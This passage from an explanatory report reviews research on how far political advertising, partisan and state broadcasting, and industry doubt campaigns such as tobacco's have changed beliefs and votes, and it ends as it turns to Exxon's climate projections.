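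Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes instead of survey answers. They randomly assigned digital advertisements to voting precincts and delivered more than 1.1 million views. The effect on the Democratic vote share was small.

While all these experiments add messages to a campaign, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed them. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block the results. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they removed every political advertisement from the feeds of users chosen at random from samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Users who kept the advertisements saw an average of 23 a week on Facebook and six on Instagram. Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization,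 turnout, donations, trust in the election or opinions of the candidates.

The kind of advertising that campaigns bought partly explains this. Campaigns showed their presidential advertisements mainly to their own supporters. Under the broader of two definitions of a presidential advertisement, 46% of those that Facebook users saw were meant to raise money and only 26% to persuade.

Advertising can also be worth paying for when its effect is too small to detect. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a party gained two net votes for every hundred of its supporters who saw all the Facebook advertisements rather than none. Net votes include both votes added for the party and votes taken from its opponent. The interval around the estimate runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the true figure may be zero, but the data are also compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. An earlier estimate for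 television was about six.

### Russian accounts and Cambridge Analytica

Eady and colleagues, writing in *Nature Communications* in 2023, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. After the election, many people suspected that covert online operations had succeeded where ordinary campaigning fails. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, had used thousands of social media accounts to pose as Americans. The study linked repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans to the posts that could have reached them on Twitter. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Those users were disproportionately strong Republicans, whom the posts had little room to move towards Donald Trump. Everyone saw far more posts from American politicians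 and news organisations.

The study was not an experiment, and its sample was small enough that it could have missed a small effect. It also covered only Twitter. The Russian operation also used Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Russian intelligence officers stole Democratic Party emails that reached voters through ordinary news coverage. The study is good evidence against the idea that fake Twitter accounts converted large numbers of people, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the stolen emails.

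Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed to hold about 5,000 pieces of data on each of some 230 million American adults and to match messages to their personalities. It had also obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles, mostly without the owners' knowledge. After examining the company's records, Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the 5,000 figure was probably an exaggeration, that the methods were largely standard, and that some staff had privately worried about the gap between the sales pitch and the work. The company never published a controlled test showing that its personality profiles changed votes.

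Other researchers' tests give modest support to microtargeting, which means choosing messages for individuals using data about them. In a separate part of the Meta experiment, Allcott and colleagues removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of named people. These made up most of the presidential advertising on Facebook, and removing them had no reliable effect either. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's results also suggest that targeting adds little, because different people responded to advertisements in much the same way. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin and colleagues, 2023) did find an advantage of 70% or more over untargeted messages in one of its studies, but mainly for one of two policies. Using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message brought no further gain. Because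 untargeted messages have small effects, messages that are 70% more effective still change opinions only slightly.

### Changing the feed

A platform has more control than an advertiser because it decides the order of everything its users see. Several research teams have tested what happens when that order changes or when people stop using the platform. Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, studied users who gave up their accounts before the election. Leaving reduced their political participation, mostly online. People who left Facebook also knew less general news and may have believed less misinformation.

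*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the same partnership with Meta that replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) found that showing users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

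Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study. The comparison group was therefore not using Meta's usual algorithm, and may have been using a milder one.

Experiments on X (formerly Twitter) have since found effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without needing the company's cooperation. Showing fewer posts hostile to the other party warmed users' feelings towards it by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more cooled them by a similar amount. Such changes in feeling need not affect any vote or policy.

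Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closer to measuring political opinion. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Users who were moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Their party identification did not change. Moving users off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because the algorithm had already led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing. This could also explain some of the null results at Meta, since switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

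### When a small effect matters

A small average effect can still do harm, most obviously by deciding a close election, even though none of this evidence shows a campaign reversing the opinions of a whole population. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 269 switchers would have reversed the result. If one contact in 800 persuades a voter to switch, the losing campaign would have needed about 215,000 more contacts. That success rate is a best guess that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other side would have been making contacts too.

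Campaigns can also spend money on making their advertisements more persuasive. If advertisements vary as much as Hewitt and colleagues found, the best of ten will be almost 80% more effective than the average one, provided that testing can identify it. Their simulations of a Senate race use an earlier estimate that untested advertising costs $200 per vote. In these simulations, a campaign with $1 million to spend gains about 1,600 additional votes by testing its advertisements first, and one with $5 million gains about 15,200. The gain grows faster than the budget because the richer campaign can afford more tests and then shows the winning advertisement to more people. The calculation assumes that advertisements that do best in surveys also do best on the air, which is plausible but largely untested.

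Campaigns may also find tactics that persuade more people than current ones do. Writing for the political science website Good Authority, Kalla and Broockman recall that the first experiments on getting out the vote were discouraging too. Ordinary appeals raised turnout by about 0.2 percentage points. Campaigners then began to draw on psychology, for example by using social pressure, and the effects rose to about two points. They have not made a similar breakthrough in persuading voters in general elections, though nobody can rule one out.

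An average also includes people whom nothing would persuade. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, report that Working America used its early experiments of 2016 to find the voters who responded and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. Their journal article gives more reason for caution, because its four estimates for this stage rely on comparisons without random assignment and average just under one point, again indistinguishable from zero. In North Carolina, a leaflet about the governor's support for a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms attracted black voters but repelled white ones, which the organisation discovered only by testing it. A minority of voters can be persuaded, but finding them takes money and time, and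 a message that wins them over may lose others.

Repeated exposure is harder to assess. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands, and they point out that many such effects could add up to a large one. The best test of this is the experiment that removed political advertising from Facebook. The average user in the comparison group saw 132 political advertisements during the study, with no detectable effect. But the study covered the last six weeks of a presidential race, when voters are hardest to persuade, so its result cannot be extended to years of exposure to a partisan channel or to state propaganda.

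Opposing campaigns make all of these estimates harder to interpret. Critics of the older research on "minimal effects" argued that campaigns only seem weak because they cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman reply that cancellation cannot explain their result, because an opponent who does not know which voters are in the experiment cannot respond only to them. They are right that cancellation does not bias the measurement, but the experiments measure the effect of a little more campaigning. A campaign that stopped altogether might lose a lot of support.

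Under Zaller's averaging, an experiment that adds a single message can find almost no effect even in a contest where a side that didn't campaign would lose badly. Suppose that by October a voter holds 50 considerations in favour of a proposal and 50 against. One more in favour raises the chance that she supports it from 50% to 50.5%, a change no ordinary experiment would detect. If the supporters had never campaigned and she held only 10 considerations in favour and the same 50 against, the chance would be 17%.

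Kalla and Broockman have some evidence against this reading for candidate elections. Hardly any of the voters they studied had a persuasive visit from another campaign, and persuasion also failed in races where neither side campaigned much. But voters in those races can still see the party labels. A well-funded campaign about an unfamiliar product, with no party labels and no organised opponent, would meet much less resistance than the campaigns in most of these experiments.

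## When has sustained media propaganda changed what a population believes or does?

Natural experiments on partisan and state broadcasting have often found larger effects than the field experiments on leaflets and advertisements. Their comparisons are less reliable, though, because exposure depended on accidents of geography and business rather than random assignment.

### One partisan channel among many

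Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. By November 2000, a fifth of the towns with cable in 28 states could receive it. Which towns got it first depended largely on when the local cable company signed a contract and whether it had room for another channel. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared votes in 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. In the elections before the channel existed, vote shares had changed by similar amounts in both groups of towns.

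Republican candidates for the Senate also gained about 0.7 points, although Fox gave most of their races little coverage. The channel therefore seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at about 200,000 votes, which they think was probably decisive in such a close election.

The share of viewers whom Fox persuaded is much less certain. Among those not already voting Republican, it is 3 to 8% if viewers include anyone who recalled watching the channel in the past week, and 11 to 28% if they include only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour at a stretch. The second range is higher because the same number of extra votes is divided by a much smaller audience.

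Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study had treated as lacking Fox did receive it. With better records, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. They also found a new source of variation, the channel's number in the local line-up. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and cable companies often numbered new channels in the order they arrived. A typical difference in position led people to watch Fox for 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote among those extra viewers by 0.3 points. The numbering did not predict how areas had voted before Fox, or how much local satellite subscribers, whose line-up was the same everywhere, watched Fox.

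Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose news and how the news changes their politics. In the model, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican candidate's vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched Fox and the channel moved further right. Bush won in 2004 by about 2.4 points, so an effect of 3.59 points would have decided that election.

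The later figures need more caution than the first. By 2008 almost every cable subscriber could receive Fox, so no large group of towns without it remained for comparison. The model therefore has to extrapolate from small differences in viewing time to a country with no Fox. It also cannot show how many viewers would have turned to conservative talk radio instead.

### Control of the airwaves

The political content of German radio changed twice within four years. Until 1929, stations broadcast mainly music, lectures and other cultural programmes. The democratic Weimar government then added political news slanted in its favour and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. The Nazis took over the stations when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

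Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in each district from the location and power of the transmitters. They compared how the Nazi vote changed where people could and could not receive broadcasts. In September 1930, when broadcasts opposed the Nazis, the party won 18.2% of the vote, but would have won an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, when broadcasts favored the party, it won 43.9%, against an estimated 41.0% without radio. By this estimate, five weeks of favorable broadcasts account for about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November.

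Radio was apparently more persuasive under Germany's democratic government than under the Nazis. Adena and colleagues estimate that it persuaded 36.8% of its audience not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, and 9.8% to vote for the Nazi party in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to persuade people not to vote for a party than to vote for it, since they can simply stay at home. Both estimates depend on a guess that four voters listened to each registered radio.

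Engineers had built the transmitters near big cities, so districts with good reception differed from the rest in other ways, which could also have affected their votes. The best evidence against this explanation is that the link between reception and voting reversed when the programmes changed. Better reception went with smaller Nazi gains in 1930 and larger ones in 1933, whichever year's signal map the researchers used, and a fixed difference between town and country would not produce both results. The terror of early 1933 is harder to rule out as a cause, because the Nazis arrested Communist leaders and suspended civil liberties in those same five weeks.

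Some historians think that scholars have too readily believed what Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said about the power of his broadcasts. The estimates partly support this view, suggesting that the Nazis would still have won about 41% of the vote without radio.

Russian television produced a larger effect in 1999. NTV was then the only national channel outside the government's control, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without its signal in that December's parliamentary election. By its estimate, NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Adena and colleagues cite a persuasion rate of 65% for NTV's message against the government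 party.

NTV's reach was not strictly random, so the estimate depends on statistical controls for differences between areas. But among people who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition. The size of the effect is easier to understand given that the government party was only a few months old, so few voters had settled views of it. The other national channels supported the party, and for many viewers NTV was probably the only source of bad news about the government. NTV was independent of the state but not neutral, since its owner favoured a rival party.

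### The same broadcast, opposite effects

Adena and colleagues found that, after 1933, Nazi radio increased overall both antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified partly from massacres of Jews during the Black Death in 1348–1350. In places with a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced both letters and deportations.

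The backlash implies that some listeners responded to the propaganda's message itself. If the broadcasts had changed no one's opinion and only told antisemites that the state would not punish them, that could explain a rise in denunciations but not a fall. Listeners who disbelieved the message may have concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought.

Russian television divided Ukrainians in a similar way. Ukraine took Russian channels off its cable networks in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, but many households near the border could still pick up the analogue signal with an ordinary aerial. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used differences in reception to study the elections that followed. They estimate that the broadcasts substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates, mainly by changing how people voted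 rather than whether they did. Most of the effect came from voters who already leaned strongly towards Russia. Among voters who leaned the other way, the broadcasts could make a pro-Russian vote less likely.

People who live where Russian signals are strong may differ politically from people who live further away, so the estimate depends on how well the study controls for those differences. If the estimate is right, the average gain in votes came with a widening political split. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas conclude that the broadcasts pushed people on both sides further towards the extremes. A foreign government that wanted to weaken Ukraine might have welcomed that division even without the extra votes.

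### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station, called for the killing. Because Rwanda is hilly, neighbouring villages can have very different radio reception. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) matched these differences with records of prosecutions for genocide, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. More of the militia violence came from spillovers into neighbouring villages than from the broadcasts' direct effect on villages that could hear them.

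The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the standard account in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He argued that neither RTLM's reach nor the timing of its most inflammatory broadcasts matched the pattern of the killing. Most of the convicted perpetrators he interviewed said that other people, not the radio, had drawn them into the violence. He thought the station had a marginal effect, emboldening hardliners and helping them coordinate.

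The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 10% estimate attributes most of the violence to other causes, and if broadcasts persuaded a few men who then recruited their neighbours, most perpetrators would truthfully say that a neighbour recruited them. Straus's doubts are a stronger challenge to the estimate's precision. A map of radio signals shows who could have listened, but it is a poor guide to who actually listened if few people own a radio or if they gather elsewhere to hear one.

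### Two programmes and a virus

The clearest evidence that broadcasts damaged the health of their own audience comes from comparing viewers of two Fox News programmes. In early 2020, Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity presented the two most popular programmes on American cable news, one straight after the other. Carlson warned his viewers about the new coronavirus from early February. Hannity dismissed the danger at first, began to shift in late February and was treating the virus as a serious threat by mid-March. Their viewers are far more alike than viewers of Fox and CNN, so differences in their health are less likely to be due to politics.

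Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, surveyed about 1,000 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over and asked when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more often or cancelling travel. Sean Hannity's viewers changed theirs about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Tucker Carlson's about three days earlier.

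The researchers then compared counties. Counties where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's, a typical difference between counties, had roughly 30% more recorded cases by 14 March and over 20% more deaths by 28 March. A few days' delay can matter this much because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, a group that takes precautions four days late starts with two and a half times as many infections.

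Counties that prefer Hannity might also differ in ways that help a virus spread. To account for this, Bursztyn and colleagues used differences in sunset times. The programmes aired nationwide at 8 and 9 p.m. Eastern time, and more people watch television after dark. Sunset therefore affects how many people happen to watch each programme, especially where Fox is popular. Estimates based on this variation alone also linked a larger audience for Hannity to more cases and deaths.

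The study does not show how many of the dead had watched Hannity, because its county totals include people who caught the virus from a viewer. Recorded cases in March 2020 also depended on who could get a test. Deaths are easier to count, but they were still rare in most places. The sunset method is valid only if nightfall has no other effect on infection that varies with Fox's popularity. Still, the survey, the county comparison and the sunset estimates all agree, and the gap in cases began to narrow after Hannity changed his tone.

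Few people would choose to be infected, so their interests are much easier to define here than in most cases. A trusted presenter produced this result by playing down an unfamiliar danger for a few weeks, and need not have intended to deceive anyone.

### When leaders agree

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, President Bush and his officials repeatedly told Americans that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and hinted at links between its ruler, Saddam Hussein, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both claims were wrong, but most Americans came to believe them. Leading Democrats mostly accepted that the weapons existed, and Congress authorised the war by 77 votes to 23 in the Senate and 296 to 133 in the House. Few leaders therefore gave the public what Zaller would call a cue to resist the claim about weapons.

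All the evidence that official messages caused these beliefs is correlational. The whole country heard the same claims at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Survey figures reproduced by DellaVigna and Kaplan show that after the invasion, 33% of Fox viewers wrongly believed that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction, compared with 22% of other people. Fox may have misled its viewers, or people who already supported the war may have preferred Fox. The error also seems not to have depended on a single channel, since many people who didn't watch Fox shared it.

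The belief that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks may not have come from a propaganda campaign. *When Osama Became Saddam* (2004), by the political scientists Althaus and Largio, cites a poll taken two days after the attacks in which 78% of Americans already thought it likely that Saddam was personally involved. Officials who later hinted at a connection were encouraging a suspicion that most of the public already held.

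### Undoing the influence

Access to foreign news, which might correct people misled by one-sided news, changed almost nothing by itself in an experiment with university students in Beijing. The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave the students free software to get round the blocks and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

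Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, partly by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, and these changes lasted. They passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates. The students came from an elite university and may not resemble the wider population, but the experiment suggests that censorship can work even when people are able to get foreign news, because most people don't look for information they don't know exists.

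Broockman and Kalla tried something similar in the United States in September 2020. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2022), they report paying a random group of regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. Those viewers learned facts that CNN had covered and Fox had not, for example about the long-term effects of COVID-19. Some of their opinions also changed. They became less likely to think that police officers would be in greater danger if Joe Biden won the presidency, and more likely to say that Fox would not report it if Donald Trump did something wrong.

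Most of the viewers went back to Fox when the payments ended, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared. The Chinese students continued to read foreign news, and their opinions did not return to what they had been. In both experiments, people who had chosen or grown up with one-sided news changed their minds when they were paid to follow other news. Neither experiment found much demand for news from the other side beforehand.

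### The conditions that recur

Mass propaganda has had its largest effects when one source dominated, people heard it for a long time and trusted it, no effective reply reached them, and the message fitted what they already believed. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The best-supported condition for propaganda to work is that one source dominates the media. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had a smaller effect on Russians who used other sources of political news and on those who knew more about politics. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a single owner of all the American cable news channels could influence elections far more than any of the separate owners can.

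When one source dominates, few people usually hear a rebuttal. Both the Weimar government and the Nazis kept their opponents off the radio. But people may not hear a rebuttal even when one is available, as the Chinese students and the Fox viewers show, so counting the available channels overstates how much competition a source faces.

The evidence that long exposure matters is less clear. NTV influenced retired people more than working people, who watch much less television, and the modelled effect of Fox grew with its audience. But Nazi radio had an effect within only five weeks, and Hannity's viewers were lagging in their response to the virus within about a month. Steady exposure may be more important for keeping an effect than for producing it. CNN's influence faded once people stopped watching, whereas DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect of Fox, which was still on the air, was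 no smaller in 2004 than in 2000.

Evidence on trust comes mainly from surveys. *How biased media generate support for the ruling authorities* analysed a representative sample of Russians and found that people who considered state news credible rated their rulers much more highly, while how often they saw it made no significant difference. This does not prove that trust makes propaganda work, since people may trust a government's news because they already support the government. But it suggests that hours of viewing are a poor measure of influence when much of the audience is sceptical.

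A message has to fit people's existing attitudes only if they already have some on the subject. Germans without a tradition of antisemitism and Ukrainians who leaned towards the West had views that conflicted with what they heard, and the broadcasts could push them in the opposite direction. In January 2020, hardly anyone had a settled opinion about the new coronavirus, so Hannity could sway viewers who were not already hostile to precautions.

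## How have industries delayed action on harms they knew about?

A company that already sells a product gains when the public and its representatives are merely unsure whether it is harmful, because each year without a new restriction is another year of sales. Cigarette makers worked for about half a century to keep Americans unsure about the harms of smoking. Lawsuits later forced them to release many internal papers, so historians can compare what the companies knew with what they told customers.

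### The tobacco campaign

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a major study confirmed the link in 1950 (*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, 2024). The news reached most smokers later. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which then had the largest circulation in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours.

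In December 1953 the heads of the big American tobacco companies met to plan a response with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than avoiding it. On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million Americans, according to court papers cited in *TIRC Announced*, a document in the industry's archive.

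In the text, which PBS reproduces, the companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also credited four points to unnamed "distinguished authorities": lung cancer has many possible causes, the experts did not agree on the cause, nobody had proved that smoking was one, and the statistics linking it to smoking might apply equally well to other aspects of modern life. A fact-checker in 1954 would have struggled to refute most of this, because lung cancer does have several causes and some scientists still doubted that smoking was among them. But the companies did not say how much of the evidence pointed to smoking.

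The advertisement announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which soon hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to lead its scientific work. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the committee publicised independent studies that suited the industry, for instance in a pamphlet it sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers in 1954. The industry also paid for its own research and published the results only if they helped. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the method depended on giving university scientists a financial stake in the controversy.

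The cigarette makers had a model in the sugar industry. It had set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired its first scientific director in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, operated until the late 1990s. In a 1969 internal memo, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the method, writing that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind.

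The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006 and ordered them to publish corrections about the harm smoking does, its addictiveness, the lack of any real benefit from "light" and low-tar cigarettes, their manipulation of cigarette design to deliver more nicotine, and the harm from secondhand smoke. After years of appeals, the corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement. The judgment is strong evidence that the companies set out to deceive people, but it does not show how many people they deceived.

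### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues used a computer model to show how a company can mislead people who reason well, even if it shares only genuine research.

1. Everyone knows that an old treatment works 50% of the time. A new one really works 55% of the time, but as far as anyone knows its success rate could be either 55% or 45%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, those who think it is better try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing new.
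3. Scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues. They then update their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. Policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical, with an average confidence of 25%, and update it on the results of whichever scientists they listen to.
5. A propagandist sees every result. In each round he passes on to the policymakers only the studies in which the new treatment did worse than the old one. He invents nothing and has no influence over the scientists.

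The propagandist depends on other people's studies that get the wrong result by chance. If each study has 10 patients, a new treatment that is better than the old one will still help fewer than half of the patients in about 26% of studies. If each study has 1,000 patients, this will happen in fewer than 0.1% of studies. Scientists who divide 1,000 patients into groups of 10 will therefore produce about 26 misleading studies, while a single trial with all 1,000 will almost certainly get the right result.

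Because the two possible success rates are 55% and 45%, each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same number, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Suppose 20 scientists each treat 10 patients. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists hears, on average, of a surplus of ten, which raises her confidence from 25% to about 71%.

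But the propagandist can usually find about five misleading studies among the 20, which together contain about 16 more failures than successes. If he sends her these as well, the failures she sees outnumber the successes by about six, and her confidence falls to about 9%. After a few more rounds, the scientists are nearly certain that the new treatment is better, while she is nearly certain that it is worse. She would have to listen to about 16 of the 20 scientists for the successes and failures to balance.

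In this example, the policymaker receives some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the model without this double counting, and the propagandist lost some, but not all, of his power. Having more scientists helped him if policymakers still listened to only a few, because he had more studies to choose from. A propagandist who pays for his own research does best with tiny studies. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures. Journalists can unintentionally have a similar effect if they balance each study on one side with a study on the other.

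The model's policymakers update correctly on each study but naively ignore why it reached them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, by contrast, the public knows how the persuader chose his evidence. A policymaker who knew how the propagandist selected studies would expect him to find about ten unfavourable ones out of 20 if the new treatment were worse, so receiving only five should reassure her that it isn't.

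Selective sharing also works best when the true effect is small. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, fewer than 5% of the 10-patient studies would mislead. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times, so sound studies of it rarely misled. This may be why the Frank Statement disputed what the statistics meant instead of offering contrary ones. The model probably fits weaker links better, such as the one between secondhand smoke and disease.

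### What Americans believed

Gallup first asked Americans whether smoking was a cause of lung cancer between 9 and 14 January 1954, days after the Frank Statement. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) reports that 82% had heard of the possible link but only 39% believed it was real. By June, 90% had heard of it, but the share who believed it was still 39%.

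The table shows later answers from Duch and colleagues alongside the share of adults who told Gallup they had smoked in the past week, as reported in Moore's *Nine of Ten Americans View Smoking as Harmful* (1999).

| Poll | Recent event | Said smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Smoked that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | Frank Statement | 39% | 45% |
| June 1957 | American Cancer Society report | 50% | 42% |
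| June 1962 | British doctors' report on smoking | 47% | not available |
| March 1964 | US Surgeon General's report | 62% | not available |
| July 1969 | Anti-smoking messages on air since 1967 | 67% | 40% |
| April 1972 | End of broadcast cigarette advertising in 1971 | 71% | 43% |
| August 1977 | | 81% | 38% |
| July 1990 | | 94% | 27% |

Sources disagree on the exact figures. For the July 1969 poll, Duch and colleagues give 67%, Moore gives 70%, and Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* (2004) gives 64%.

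Belief that smoking causes lung cancer stalled at around half the public from 1957 to 1962, as the tobacco companies would have wanted. It rose again after January 1964, when the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer. But the companies never convinced a majority that the link was false. The share who rejected it peaked at 32% in late 1957, when another fifth had no opinion. If the campaign worked, it slowed the spread of the belief but did not reverse it.

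The polls cannot show whether the campaign worked. Gallup had not asked about lung cancer before it began, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. There is also no comparable population that the campaign missed. Belief in the link between smoking and lung cancer followed a similar path in Canada, from 38% in 1954 to 54% in 1963, but Canadians and Americans use much the same media. The pause after 1957 might have occurred only because no equally prominent American report came out in those years, and smokers had their own reasons to dismiss bad news.

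A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how dangerous people thought smoking was. In 1949, 60% of Americans called it harmful, but Moore concludes from follow-up questions that they thought the harm was less serious than people do today. A campaign could convince someone that the risk was remote even if she still agreed that cigarettes cause cancer.

### When opponents got airtime

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to insist on publicity for research that suited it. The rule began to hurt the companies in 1967, when the Federal Communications Commission decided that it also covered cigarette advertisements. Stations that ran them now had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. When Congress banned cigarette advertising from radio and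 television at the start of 1971, stations no longer had to air the anti-smoking messages, and most of them disappeared.

Americans bought fewer cigarettes per adult while anti-smoking messages ran on television, and somewhat more again in the few years after the messages stopped. *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, a review that uses tobacco as its best-documented comparison, reports that several studies measured the effect of anti-smoking advertising and all concluded that it reduced smoking. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, poorer Americans had responded little to the health scares of the 1950s, which appeared mostly in print, but responded much more to the television messages.

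This is some of the best evidence that an opposing campaign can weaken an industry's campaign, but it is not an experiment. The whole country saw the messages at once, soon after the Surgeon General's report and the first warning labels, so their effect is hard to isolate. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* notes that evaluations of later anti-smoking campaigns also lack formal control groups, though the benefits do shrink when the campaigns stop.

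How the messages worked is also uncertain. Gallup recorded no lasting fall in the share of adults who smoked until after 1972, so many people may have cut down without quitting. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose only about five percentage points between March 1964 and July 1969, so the messages may have worked more by reminding smokers of a known danger than by convincing anyone that it existed.

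Opponents of smoking did not have to match the industry's spending, because the rule gave them airtime. Downs's reasoning implies that people have little incentive to pay for a reply, and the rule got around this problem. But it provided airtime for replies only while the advertisements ran, so the replies ended when the advertisements did.

### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

Oil companies faced a similar threat from research on global warming, and some did the research themselves. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by staff at Exxon (ExxonMobil after its 1999 merger with Mobil). Twelve of the documents, dated between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 temperature projections. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with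 outside researchers, and had taken the other four from published work.

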